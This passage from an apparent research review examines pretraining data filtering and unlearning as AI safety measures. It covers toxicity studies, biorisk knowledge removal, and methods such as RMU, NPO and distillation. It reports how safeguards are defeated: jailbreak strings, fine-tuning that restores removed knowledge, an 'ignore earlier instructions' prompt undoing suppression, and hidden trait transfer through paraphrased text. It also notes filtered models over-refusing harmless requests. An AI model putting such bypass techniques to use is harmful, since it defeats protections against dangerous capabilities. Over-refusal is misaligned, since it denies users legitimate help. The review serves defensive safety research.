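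| Treatment | ToxiGen toxicity, clean | ToxiGen toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 39.27 | 37.62 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
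| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. After each treatment, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. The difference was small for fine-tuning on examples and large for steering and DPO. Above 10% 4chan data, toxicity under steering rose again but stayed below that of the clean model.

The group also attacked both models with strings of text that a search program had found to make them comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded for 80% of requests on the clean model and 82% on the 4chan model. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%. With 200 requests, the two steered models differ by only 15 successes, which could well be due to chance.

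### Doubts about the 4chan result

Strong steering makes the 4chan model look best but also damages it most. Its loss is 3.23, a perplexity of about 25, compared with 13 for the untreated clean model, and a model that writes nonsense will rarely write a recognisable insult. It is fairer to compare models that predict text about equally well, such as the 4chan model with medium steering (loss 2.85) and the clean model with strong steering (2.88). Of these two, the 4chan model is still far less toxic on ToxiGen, scoring 8.19 against 19.82.

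The group's second test, RealToxicityPrompts, consists of passages from the web. On this test, the same two models scored 14.28 and 13.33, so the advantage disappeared. But after DPO, the 4chan model scored 13.02 and the clean model 29.67, with almost equal losses. Damage from steering therefore can't explain the whole result.

The choice of 4chan is a bigger problem, because its posts differ from C4 in much more than toxicity. They are informal arguments between anonymous people, often about politics and minorities, and ToxiGen consists of statements about minorities. The 4chan model may have learned more about this subject or style simply by training on more of it, abusive or not. A third model, trained with 10% harmless forum posts, could have separated these effects from the effect of toxicity.

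The experiment also doesn't quite match the choice most developers face, because few would deliberately add abuse to their data. Mendu and colleagues estimate that 4.1% of Common Crawl pages are toxic, which suggests that unfiltered web data would be closer to the 5% condition than to the 10% one. With 5% 4chan posts, DPO reduced toxicity on ToxiGen to 33.91, and the improvement over the clean model was less than half as large as with 10%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the best share may differ for other models. They chose 10% because it gave the lowest toxicity under steering in these same tests, which probably overstates its benefit a little.

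The models were also very weak. They scored between 31% and 33% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%. A larger model might learn a clear concept of toxicity from the few examples that a filter misses, so adding more would help less. Or it might learn more from the added abuse. We can't tell which from this experiment.

Both this study and the one from 2023 used Perspective API to score output. Longpre and colleagues warn that such services can change over time without users seeing how, which makes old scores hard to reproduce. After 31 December 2026 it will be impossible to rerun the scoring at all, because Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives that date as the last day of service. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how heavily research had come to depend on this one proprietary tool. Anyone repeating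 the 4chan experiment after the shutdown will need a new scoring tool and will have to rescore the clean model with it too.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have tested related ideas rather than repeating the experiment, and their results are mixed. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) took nearly the opposite approach. It estimates which training tokens contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their influence during training. This made models up to ten times less toxic than untreated ones and up to three times less toxic than those treated with standard methods such as DPO. Developers can therefore reduce toxic output greatly without teaching a model more about toxicity, though a low toxicity score doesn't show that the model can still recognise abuse.

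*Alignment Pretraining* found that training on examples of bad behaviour can have lasting harmful effects. Models trained on ordinary web text about AI, much of which describes AI systems behaving badly, misbehaved more often than models whose developers had filtered such text out. But on questions drawn from textbooks, both kinds of model misbehaved 40% of the time. Adding invented examples of AI behaving well, about 1% of the training tokens, reduced this to 6%. For some kinds of behaviour, adding good examples may therefore work better than removing bad ones or adding more of them.

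Other work suggests that a model can get better at recognising harmful content without becoming more likely to reproduce it. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, inserted short safety labels throughout the training text of models with 1.7 billion weights. The models became better at classifying unsafe text, and attacks on them succeeded less often.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the same separation inside finished assistants with 8 to 32 billion weights. They estimated how much setting each weight to zero would raise the loss on harmful answers, then zeroed the weights with the largest effect, except those the model also needed for ordinary tasks. Changing at most one weight in 100,000 sharply reduced harmful answers, even under jailbreaks. The models could still detect harmful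 requests and explain what was wrong with them, but they also refused more harmless requests.

This separation seems to come mostly from post-training. In models that had only been pretrained, Orgad and colleagues found it much harder to remove harmful answers without damaging other abilities. This may partly explain why filtering moved both abilities together in 2023, and why 4chan posts seemed harmful until the models received further treatment. But the altered models still had the harmful knowledge, since fine-tuning them on harmful examples largely restored their ability to produce such answers.

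When the concern is what a model knows rather than how it tends to behave, the model may not need the harmful text to recognise the subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Linear probes could still tell medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as in unfiltered models, and the gap was smaller in larger models. Models trained with only the medical tokens removed from each document also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. Models trained with whole documents removed refused harmless questions nearly as often as medical ones.

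The paper's explanation is that a model can easily detect an unfamiliar subject. This doesn't help much with toxicity, because abusive posts use mostly familiar words. A filtered model will have seen "vermin" on many pages about pest control, but still needs to learn what the word means when someone applies it to a people.

Unfamiliarity is also only a rough signal. The filtered models struggled to distinguish neurology texts from infectious disease texts, both within the subject filtered from their training data. A model that had never read about virology might likewise notice that a question concerned viruses but struggle to tell a request for the dangerous technique from a question about vaccines.

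## Filtering: a model that never learned the material

To keep a model from ever learning the virus paper's technique, a developer has to find the paper and every text that repeats the technique before training starts. O'Brien and colleagues had to search about 410 million web documents. To avoid handling truly dangerous material, they used published research on subjects close to biological weapons, such as how to modify viruses, as a fairly harmless stand-in. If filtering can keep a model from learning this research, it should also work for more dangerous methods.

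### From keyword list to trained model

Experts had already collected 24,453 papers as examples of the stand-in. The group gave about 15,000 of them to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model and had it list scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. They then dropped the terms that occurred mostly in general biology papers, which left 6,178, including "coronaviruses" and "viral evolution".

About 92% of the web documents contained fewer than two of these terms, so they passed without further checks. In a test on labelled documents, the list flagged 98% of the texts about the stand-in, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about the stand-in.

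The classifier checked the others so that some could be kept. The group built it by fine-tuning ModernBERT, a small language model, on about 198,000 labelled documents. The experts' examples were nearly all scientific papers, so the group had another model rewrite them as lectures, exams and articles, which helped the classifier recognise the same facts in other kinds of text. The group also set a very cautious threshold. The classifier scored each part of a document from 0 to 1, and the whole document was removed if any part scored above 0.0105. Even after this second check, the filter removed a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that Covid-19 had cut short.

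The models trained first on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text with many scientific papers. The group compared two main filters. The *strong filter* used only the keyword list and removed 8.4% of the documents in the first stage and 9.4% in the second. The *weak filter* was the same in the first stage but added the classifier in the second, where it removed 5%. Other text replaced the removed documents, so every model trained on the same number of tokens.

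### How much the models still knew

The group tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about the stand-in research. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest option scores 46%. Three other models all answered the same 405 questions correctly when shown only the options. The group removed these questions and called the remaining 868 *robust*. In a harder test, they left the options out of the prompt and measured which of the four answers the model gave the highest probability.

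The raw accuracy on the robust questions includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (accuracy − 25%) / 75%

The table includes this estimate. Its last column gives the score on MMLU, the general exam.

| Model | Robust questions | Estimated share known | Options not listed | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
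| Unfiltered | 43.2% | 24% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 34.7% | 13% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 33.9% | 12% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Filtering roughly halved the models' knowledge as measured by the first test and left them close to chance on the second. The difference may come partly from the format, since a model that sees the options can rule out implausible ones without knowing the answer. Other abilities held up well. The unfiltered model averaged 56.1% across MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading, compared with 55.5% for the strongly filtered model and 57.9% for the weakly filtered one.

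A similar experiment at Anthropic had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They reported a "33% relative" reduction in harmful knowledge because guessing gives 25%, and the model's margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. By the formula above, the share of answers the model knew fell from about 12% to about 8%.

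Each accuracy figure has a margin of 0.4 points, so the true reduction could plausibly be between 25% and 41%. The group tried several thresholds, and the reported reduction comes from one of them. At that threshold, they found no significant drop in general knowledge, science, mathematics, code or prose.

Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can do well in tests and still make a poor filter. Of the six ways they compared to find harmful text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules was the most accurate on their test documents, but it was too expensive to run on the whole dataset. When they used it only to check what a smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting filter didn't reduce harmful knowledge and may have increased it slightly. They suspect the test documents, which a model wrote, were too unlike real web pages.

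### Can the knowledge come back?

Anyone who has a model's weights can try to teach it what the developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning their filtered models on the experts' papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, which took around 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with only post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly disabled the post-training safeguards but didn't bring back the filtered knowledge.

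The group concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, because someone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. Creating the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous methods might be even harder to assemble.

Filtering looks much weaker in another study, *DETER*, in which Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi removed medical documents from the training data of models with up to about 1 billion weights. They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as one trained on unfiltered data. For the largest model, this took only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel and 1/3,000 of what O'Brien and colleagues used.

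The two studies used different models, subjects and measures. A model can get better at predicting medical papers just by picking up their style and common vocabulary, whereas the questions in WMDP-Bio mostly require particular facts. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that filtering will withstand 300 million tokens of fine-tuning for every subject.

Glarou and Jaggi made the knowledge harder to restore by using some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on medical text that changed the weights to *raise* the loss. The largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. It predicted general text almost as well as before but did slightly worse on biology questions than the model with filtering alone.

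O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filter with false documents. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the experts' papers in two ways, one with errors that a layperson wouldn't notice and one that replaced most of the content with muddled school biology. They added the rewritten papers to the second training stage. The false papers slowed relearning slightly on one test, but overall adding them was no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the stand-in questions. The researchers suspect that the false papers still taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

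#### Knowledge from the prompt

Fine-tuning is unnecessary if the user can supply the missing information in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A model with a search tool could find such text itself.

The group point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model, but a model might still help by explaining a difficult paper or combining several. A post-training safeguard called *circuit breaking*, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, did stop the models from using the abstracts. But every combination of safeguards failed when the group both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. A filtered model's ability to use supplied material can also be useful to developers who keep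 their weights private, since they could give trusted users access to a database of what was removed.

#### Knowledge from related text

A model may also infer some of what the filter removed. Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes all animals and plants, from its training data. But *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a linear probe trained on 37 examples could predict virulence, the severity of the harm a virus does, from Evo 2's internal activations. It performed 77% better than the best probe on Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model.

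This suggests that Evo 2 learned something relevant from the DNA that remained. It doesn't show how effective the filter was, because the comparison was with a language model, not an unfiltered Evo 2.

### Removing words instead of documents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as effective against some undesired capabilities but lists high cost, errors and damage to the dataset's quality as obstacles. Some of the damage occurs because filters discard whole documents because of a few sentences. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed only the tokens that concerned the unwanted subject, again using medicine as the test case.

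Even a few words in a document can affect what a model learns. GPT-2's developers trained it on English documents, but it learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them. To prevent this, a document filter would have had to discard every English page with a French quotation.

Rathi and Radford tried two methods. With *loss masking*, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. *Removal* also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

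Both methods need a label for every token, which people can't provide at this scale. Rathi and Radford used a tool that splits the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, into thousands of features with short descriptions, and found 600 related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were strongly active, and included neighbouring tokens with weaker activity to catch whole phrases like "insert the catheter". They then trained a small classifier, which needs little compute, on a sample of the labelled text and used it to label the full dataset. The classifier reads the words on both sides of a token because "virus" can mean a disease or a computer program, and the next few words may show which.

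Token filtering made the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, about as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, it was about as bad as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the computation. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Compared with unfiltered models, they did slightly worse on biology and about as well on other subjects.

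In a comparison of filters of varying strictness, removing tokens damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than removing whole documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge. Token filtering also made the medical knowledge harder to restore. In their largest model, Rathi and Radford needed almost nine times as many fine-tuning tokens to undo token filtering as to undo document filtering. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the factor was only about two.

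The results depend heavily on the classifier. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to its labels, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate if the model is large enough, but it also removes more useful text. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, so the benefit of filtering could shrink again at larger sizes than they tested.

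#### Handling a subject the model never learned

A model that lacks medical knowledge may answer medical questions anyway. One filtered model produced an answer calling bone cysts a type of bacteria. Others gave fluent answers that were completely false. Developers therefore still have to teach a filtered model what to do when someone asks about the missing subject.

After training to refuse health questions, the model filtered by token removal refused new ones about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model filtered by loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one.

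Refusal is only one way to handle a subject properly, and it is the easiest to teach. A nurse who asks about a safe dose needs a correct answer, which a model without medical knowledge can't give unless someone supplies the information. Developers of closed models could restore the missing material for selected users. Rathi and Radford found that most of the effect of filtering comes early in training, so they expect a developer could do this without training a new model from scratch.

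*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that keeps the text but concentrates knowledge of a subject in one part of the model, which a developer can then remove. On Wikipedia articles about biology and about warfare, this method removed more of the target knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of knowledge about other subjects. However, the model learns less from the same amount of computation.

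### Why filtering might work for facts but not for behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filter produced a lasting safeguard, but in earlier studies, models trained without toxic text had sometimes been easier to attack than unfiltered ones. To explain the difference, the researchers hypothesize that filtering can durably suppress knowledge but not propensities.

They tested the claim about propensities on two models with 1.7 billion weights from Maini and colleagues' safety-pretraining project, one trained on unfiltered data and the other on data without toxic and harmful text. They attacked both models through prompts, activations and fine-tuning. Another model then judged the answers to 250 harmful requests.

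The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and it was much more vulnerable to one type of prompt attack. Circuit breaking protected both models well. These results fit the hypothesis, since the bad behaviour was still easy to bring out after a developer had removed the bad examples.

But the results fit other explanations too. The models in this test were about a quarter of the size of those in the main experiment, had different training data and, unlike the larger models, had been through post-training. The filter may also have missed more, because "harmful text" is a much vaguer target than research on viruses. O'Brien and colleagues caution against extending the result to large models. A better test would remove both a body of facts and a kind of behaviour from the same training data, then attack the resulting model in both areas.

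#### Evidence that filtering can change behaviour

Filtering does change how a model tends to behave. Longpre and colleagues found that toxicity filters reduced toxic output. *Alignment Pretraining* filtered out text about AI, then had models choose between a safe and a harmful action in thousands of invented situations. The filtering reduced harmful choices from 45% to 31% on questions based on articles and from 40% to 22% on questions based on textbooks. Adding documents about AI behaving badly left the rate on the textbook questions at 40%.

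The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models narrowed after both had the same post-training. On the article questions, it shrank from 14 percentage points to between 4 and 10, depending on the instructions in the prompt.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) found a similar benefit at a later stage of training. The researchers started with 1,000 ordinary conversations that had all passed a content check and removed those they predicted would cause bad behaviour. Fine-tuning on the rest did the least harm in all four models, as measured by a multiple-choice test, though filtering with a simpler classifier did equally well on one. Discarding half the conversations at random usually gave the worst result, which shows that the choice of text mattered, not just the amount.

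A filter that checks only content can still miss text that changes a model's behaviour. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model with a preference for a certain animal paraphrased unrelated text, and the researchers trained a copy of the same model on the paraphrases. The copy picked up the preference, even though the researchers had checked the text for any trace of it, and no keyword list or topic classifier would have caught it. For dolphins, the preference rose by about 19 percentage points. A liking for dolphins is harmless, and there is little evidence so far that preferences pass between different models this way.

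The hypothesis therefore holds up better as a claim about how long the effect of filtering lasts. Filtering can make a model less inclined to behave badly, but bad behavior is easy to teach again because teaching it takes no rare information. By contrast, someone can restore a missing laboratory method only if they already have it.

### The four examples and some mixed cases

The virus paper is the best candidate for filtering. Its technique is precise, few other documents describe it, and a vague understanding of it is little use to an attacker. But filtering may help less as models get better at science, because a model that knows general biology well might work out the missing steps.

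The forum post is at the other extreme. Filtering out such posts should make spontaneous abuse rarer, but anyone with the weights could restore it by training the model on a few thousand insults, which are easy to find or write. Filtering would also make the model somewhat worse at recognising abuse.

Filtering would probably keep a model from learning the facts in the lynching caption. The date, the place and the number of victims are precise, and a filter could remove most of the pages that give them. But judging by the filtered medical models, a model that never learned of the Duluth lynching may invent a false account when asked about it instead of admitting ignorance. It could even agree with a user who denies that the lynching happened.

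The debt notice also consists of precise facts that appear in very few documents, so removing it should work if the filter can find it. A biology filter can search for thousands of technical terms, but the wording of the notice doesn't distinguish it from news that the public should be able to read. Token-level filtering would at least limit the loss, because the developer could remove the person's name and keep the rest. A chatbot that searches the web could still find the original.

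Propaganda technique doesn't fit neatly into either category. A manual on how to turn people against a minority by repeating slogans and blaming the group for a crisis contains knowledge, but much of it also appears in thousands of books on history, advertising and rhetoric. No filter could remove it without discarding a lot of useful text. The ability to write persuasively comes from even more of the training data. The willingness to use that ability against a minority is a propensity, which post-training has to deal with.

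The manual may also list code words that a particular extremist group uses to avoid moderators. Filtering works best on precise, rare knowledge like this, so it could remove the code words. But a moderator's model needs to know them to recognise the group's posts.

A fraud such as a convincing letter from a fake bank requires fluent writing, some knowledge of how banks contact their customers and a willingness to deceive. Filtering might remove ready-made scam letters, but a capable model could write a new one using what it learned from ordinary business correspondence. The rule that knowledge should be filtered should therefore apply only when the model can't easily reconstruct that knowledge from text the developer wants to keep.

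### What developers disclose

Developers of biological models have described quite precisely some of the data they excluded. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* gives the protein model ESM3-open as another example besides Evo 2. ESM3-open's developers left a large set of viral proteins out of its training data.

Developers of language models have said less. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. In February 2026, Rathi and Radford wrote that most leading developers use basic filtering as part of their safety work. Chen and colleagues describe Anthropic's methods in far more detail, but they report an experiment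 and don't say whether the company trained any released Claude model this way.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes fairly typical filtering. Beam's developers removed sexual content, as well as duplicates to reduce memorisation. They also removed sensitive personal information from all the pretraining data, which might or might not cover a name in an old debt notice. They left out filters for individual harms, which they plan to use in future training runs, so Beam may well have learned from papers like the one on the virus.

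## Unlearning: a model made to forget after training

Filtering comes too late for a model that has already learned the technique in the virus paper. Its developer can train a replacement without the paper or change the weights of the existing model. Researchers call both methods unlearning.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Let D be the training data, F the *forget set* (the part to forget) and D − F everything else. Write A for the training process and U for the unlearning process, which takes a trained model and the forget set. Exact unlearning means that

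U(A(D), F) has the same probability distribution as A(D − F)

The condition applies to the weights, so matching answers are not enough to meet it. Two models could produce the same answer to every test question while one of them still stored the virus technique.

Approximate unlearning allows a small difference between the two distributions. A common definition, borrowed from a field called differential privacy, uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For every set S of possible weights,

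P[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D − F) ∈ S] + δ

and the inequality must also hold with the two processes swapped. If ε and δ are both 0, this is exact unlearning. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, no outcome is more than about 11% likelier after unlearning than after retraining. Even someone who inspected the weights could hardly tell which of the two the developer had done.

Few methods for language models come with such a proof. Bogen and colleagues note that researchers developed nearly all the provable methods for models that classify things rather than generate text. For language models, "approximate unlearning" usually means minimising a combined loss:

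J = a × L_forget + b × L_retain

L_forget falls as the model gets worse at the forget set, L_retain is the ordinary loss on text the model should still handle well, and a and b set the balance between them. A low J means the model behaves as intended on the developer's samples, but its weights can still be far from those of a retrained model.

### A document, a fact, a capability or a behaviour

Exact unlearning fits a *document* best, because a developer can find it in the training data and take it out.

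A *fact* may appear in many documents. If ten websites copied the debt notice, retraining without the newspaper's page would meet the definition, because the copies belong to the retained data, but the model could still learn about the auction from them. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with datasets in which each target had several near-copies, such as paraphrased questions and answers. Most unlearning methods left the influence of the near-copies in place, so the target's influence remained too. In image models, this happened even after retraining from scratch.

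A *capability*, such as doing multiplication or designing molecules, comes from so much text that nobody could list the sources. The developer instead collects examples of the capability and trains the model against them. Xu and colleagues' 2026 survey of unlearning describes ToolDelete, a method for making a model forget how to use particular software tools. When researchers used it to make one model forget a fifth of its tools, performance on those tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7, while performance on the others stayed at about 73.

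Lastly, unlearning may target a *behaviour*. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) treats toxic output as something to unlearn and tests whether it returns after an attack. A model retrained without abusive text is a doubtful standard for comparison here, because it may still be easy to prompt into toxic output, as O'Brien and colleagues found.

### Removing information and hiding it

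Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, 1948. If the right answer had been 1949, the model would have trained on different text and ended up with different weights. After complete removal, nothing about the weights should depend on which year is right. With θ for the trained weights and Y for the answer, this means

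I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is *mutual information*, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The definition only suits facts that nobody could guess from the remaining data.

*Suppression* leaves the information in the weights but makes the model less likely to express it. Refusal training and output filters work this way. Bogen and colleagues put most unlearning methods for generative models, including many that change the weights, in the same category. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) adds a level between the two, at which the internal traces of the information are weaker but still present.

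Some kinds of suppression are easier to undo than others. In *DUET* (2026), researchers added text to a model's prompt that made it withhold what it knew about Harry Potter. Its score on questions about the books fell from about 40 to 4.5, but a prompt telling it to ignore earlier instructions restored it to 37.6. The researchers then trained the model to withhold the knowledge without the added text. The override prompt raised the trained model's score only from 6.0 to 7.3, since there was no longer an instruction to ignore. But a test with prompts can't show whether fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back.

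### How the main methods work

A developer who retrains on the remaining data has to start again from random weights, but planning ahead can reduce the work. For example, a developer can train separate parts of a system on separate portions of the data, so that removing some data means retraining only the part that used it. Bogen and colleagues point out that this doesn't help with a model already trained in the usual way.

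*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. The loss has no upper limit. Lowering a token's probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 doubles its loss from 4.6 to 9.2, and the process can continue until the model no longer writes ordinary sentences. Researchers therefore usually combine gradient ascent with normal training on text the model should keep, a method called *gradient difference*.

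*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) slows down as it succeeds. It multiplies each gradient ascent step by

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

where r is the text's current probability divided by its original probability, and β is a setting. With β = 1, the factor is 1 at the start, 0.18 once the text is a tenth as probable and 0.02 once it is a hundredth as probable.

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) scrambles the model's internal activations. For each token t, let h(t) be the list of numbers at a chosen layer of the model and h₀(t) the list that the original model had there. The developer picks a random direction u once and a number c that sets how far to push. The loss is

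L = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the retained text

where ‖ ‖² is the squared distance. If the forget set is about virology, the first term pushes the activations for all such text towards the same meaningless point, which leaves later layers with little to work on. The second term keeps the activations for other text where they were, and α sets the balance. Neither term requires the model to lose what its weights store about virology, so RMU might only block the path to it.

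### Does the forgotten material come back?

One way to test whether a model has forgotten something is to fine-tune it on that material and see how quickly the knowledge returns, though the model may simply learn the answers again. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and splitting them into five groups of 157. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all five groups, fine-tuned it on four and tested it on the fifth. Since the 628 facts in the four groups should not help the model guess the other 157, a large improvement had to come from information still in the weights.

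They compared the result with that of the original model after the same fine-tuning:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

The tests covered gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. As long as the unlearning had not badly damaged other knowledge, the recovery rate was at least 88% for everything the model had learned in pretraining. This rate somewhat exaggerates recovery because it includes lucky guesses, but 88% is far too high for guessing to explain. If the original model scored 60% on questions with four options, a model that had forgotten the answers would still score 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 42%.

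Ordinary fine-tuning can also undo unlearning. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) applied five unlearning methods to a Llama model with 3 billion weights and reduced its accuracy on the forget set to 0%. Fine-tuning on data from the same source raised accuracy above 60% in the worst case. Fine-tuning on 1,000 general instructions unrelated to the forgotten facts restored some of the knowledge in most of the models. A company that adapts a downloaded model for customer service could therefore undo the unlearning by accident.

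#### Why relearning is so easy

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found a likely reason. A model's activations vary mostly along a few directions that many texts share. They vary much less along the remaining directions, which carry details of particular texts. Unlearning mainly changes the shared directions, and fine-tuning on similar text quickly restores them, often by more than 90%. In the group's simplified mathematical model, T steps of fine-tuning reverse about this share of the change along direction k:

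1 − exp(−κ σₖ² T)

Here σₖ² is the variance along that direction and κ is a constant. When an attacker has reversed 90% of the change along one direction, they have reversed only about 2% of the change along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

The group therefore designed a method that focuses unlearning on the directions with little variance. The table compares RMU with a combination of the new method and two other recent ones, using Deeb and Roger's test on Llama 3.1 8B. The figures are percentages of correct answers. Before unlearning, the model scored 65.1% on MMLU.

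| Forgotten subject | Method | Original | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| Cybersecurity | Combined | 57.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |
| Biology | RMU | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| Biology | Combined | 64.0 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |
| Years of events | RMU | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 56.8 |
| Years of events | Combined | 68.4 | 25.9 | 30.9 | 63.8 |

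After RMU, relearning brought back most of the lost knowledge. With the combined method, accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing, and MMLU scores hardly fell. This is a large improvement, but the attack used far less data than the 300 million tokens O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models. The method's success also depends on how many shared directions the developer excludes, and with a poor choice, accuracy in biology rose to 36.7% after relearning. Xiao and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

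### Copying the unlearned model into a fresh one

*Distillation* trains one model to reproduce the output probabilities of another. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began by using it to test whether training a model to behave as if it had never learned something removes the knowledge. They trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and an identical model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. The bilingual model's weights must have kept some information about Korean that no longer showed in its outputs.

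A student that started from random weights and learned to match the same outputs relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Lee and colleagues concluded that a developer should apply ordinary unlearning first and then distil the result into a fresh student. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it doesn't acquire knowledge that no longer affects those outputs. In tests with Korean and arithmetic, the students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as well as models that had never been trained on the material.

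The student can still inherit whatever the teacher's outputs reveal, as well as any damage to the teacher. In the arithmetic test, the teacher was meant to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. RMU left it with 6.8% accuracy on the forgotten operations and 62% on the others. A method that trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens left it with 1.3% and 80%, respectively. Distillation helped less after RMU than after this second method.

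Training a fresh student is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried randomising the weights only partly:

student's starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

With α = 0 the student is a copy of the unlearned model, and with α = β = 1 it starts from scratch. Values in between take less computation than starting from scratch but protect less against relearning. At the method's strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. The method used 60–80% as much computation as retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

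No company would spend that much to remove one debt notice. The method makes more sense for developers who already plan to distil a large model into a cheaper one, as many do. It is also easier to separate Korean from English than vaccine research from virus enhancement, although Lee and colleagues report that their method made the unlearning of hazardous knowledge more robust too.

### Damage and weak tests

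The table shows how much unlearning can damage a model. When Xiao and colleagues used RMU to remove biology knowledge, the MMLU score fell by almost 20 percentage points. The damage varies with the model and the settings. A survey by Xu and colleagues describes another experiment in which RMU largely preserved MMLU scores.

A broad exam can easily miss damage close to the target, such as the loss of knowledge about vaccines. The survey lists newer tests for such damage. KnowUnDo tests whether a model has forgotten more than it should, and WPU tests whether it makes up facts about a person it has supposedly forgotten. The survey also cites evidence that unlearning something narrow can make a model misaligned.

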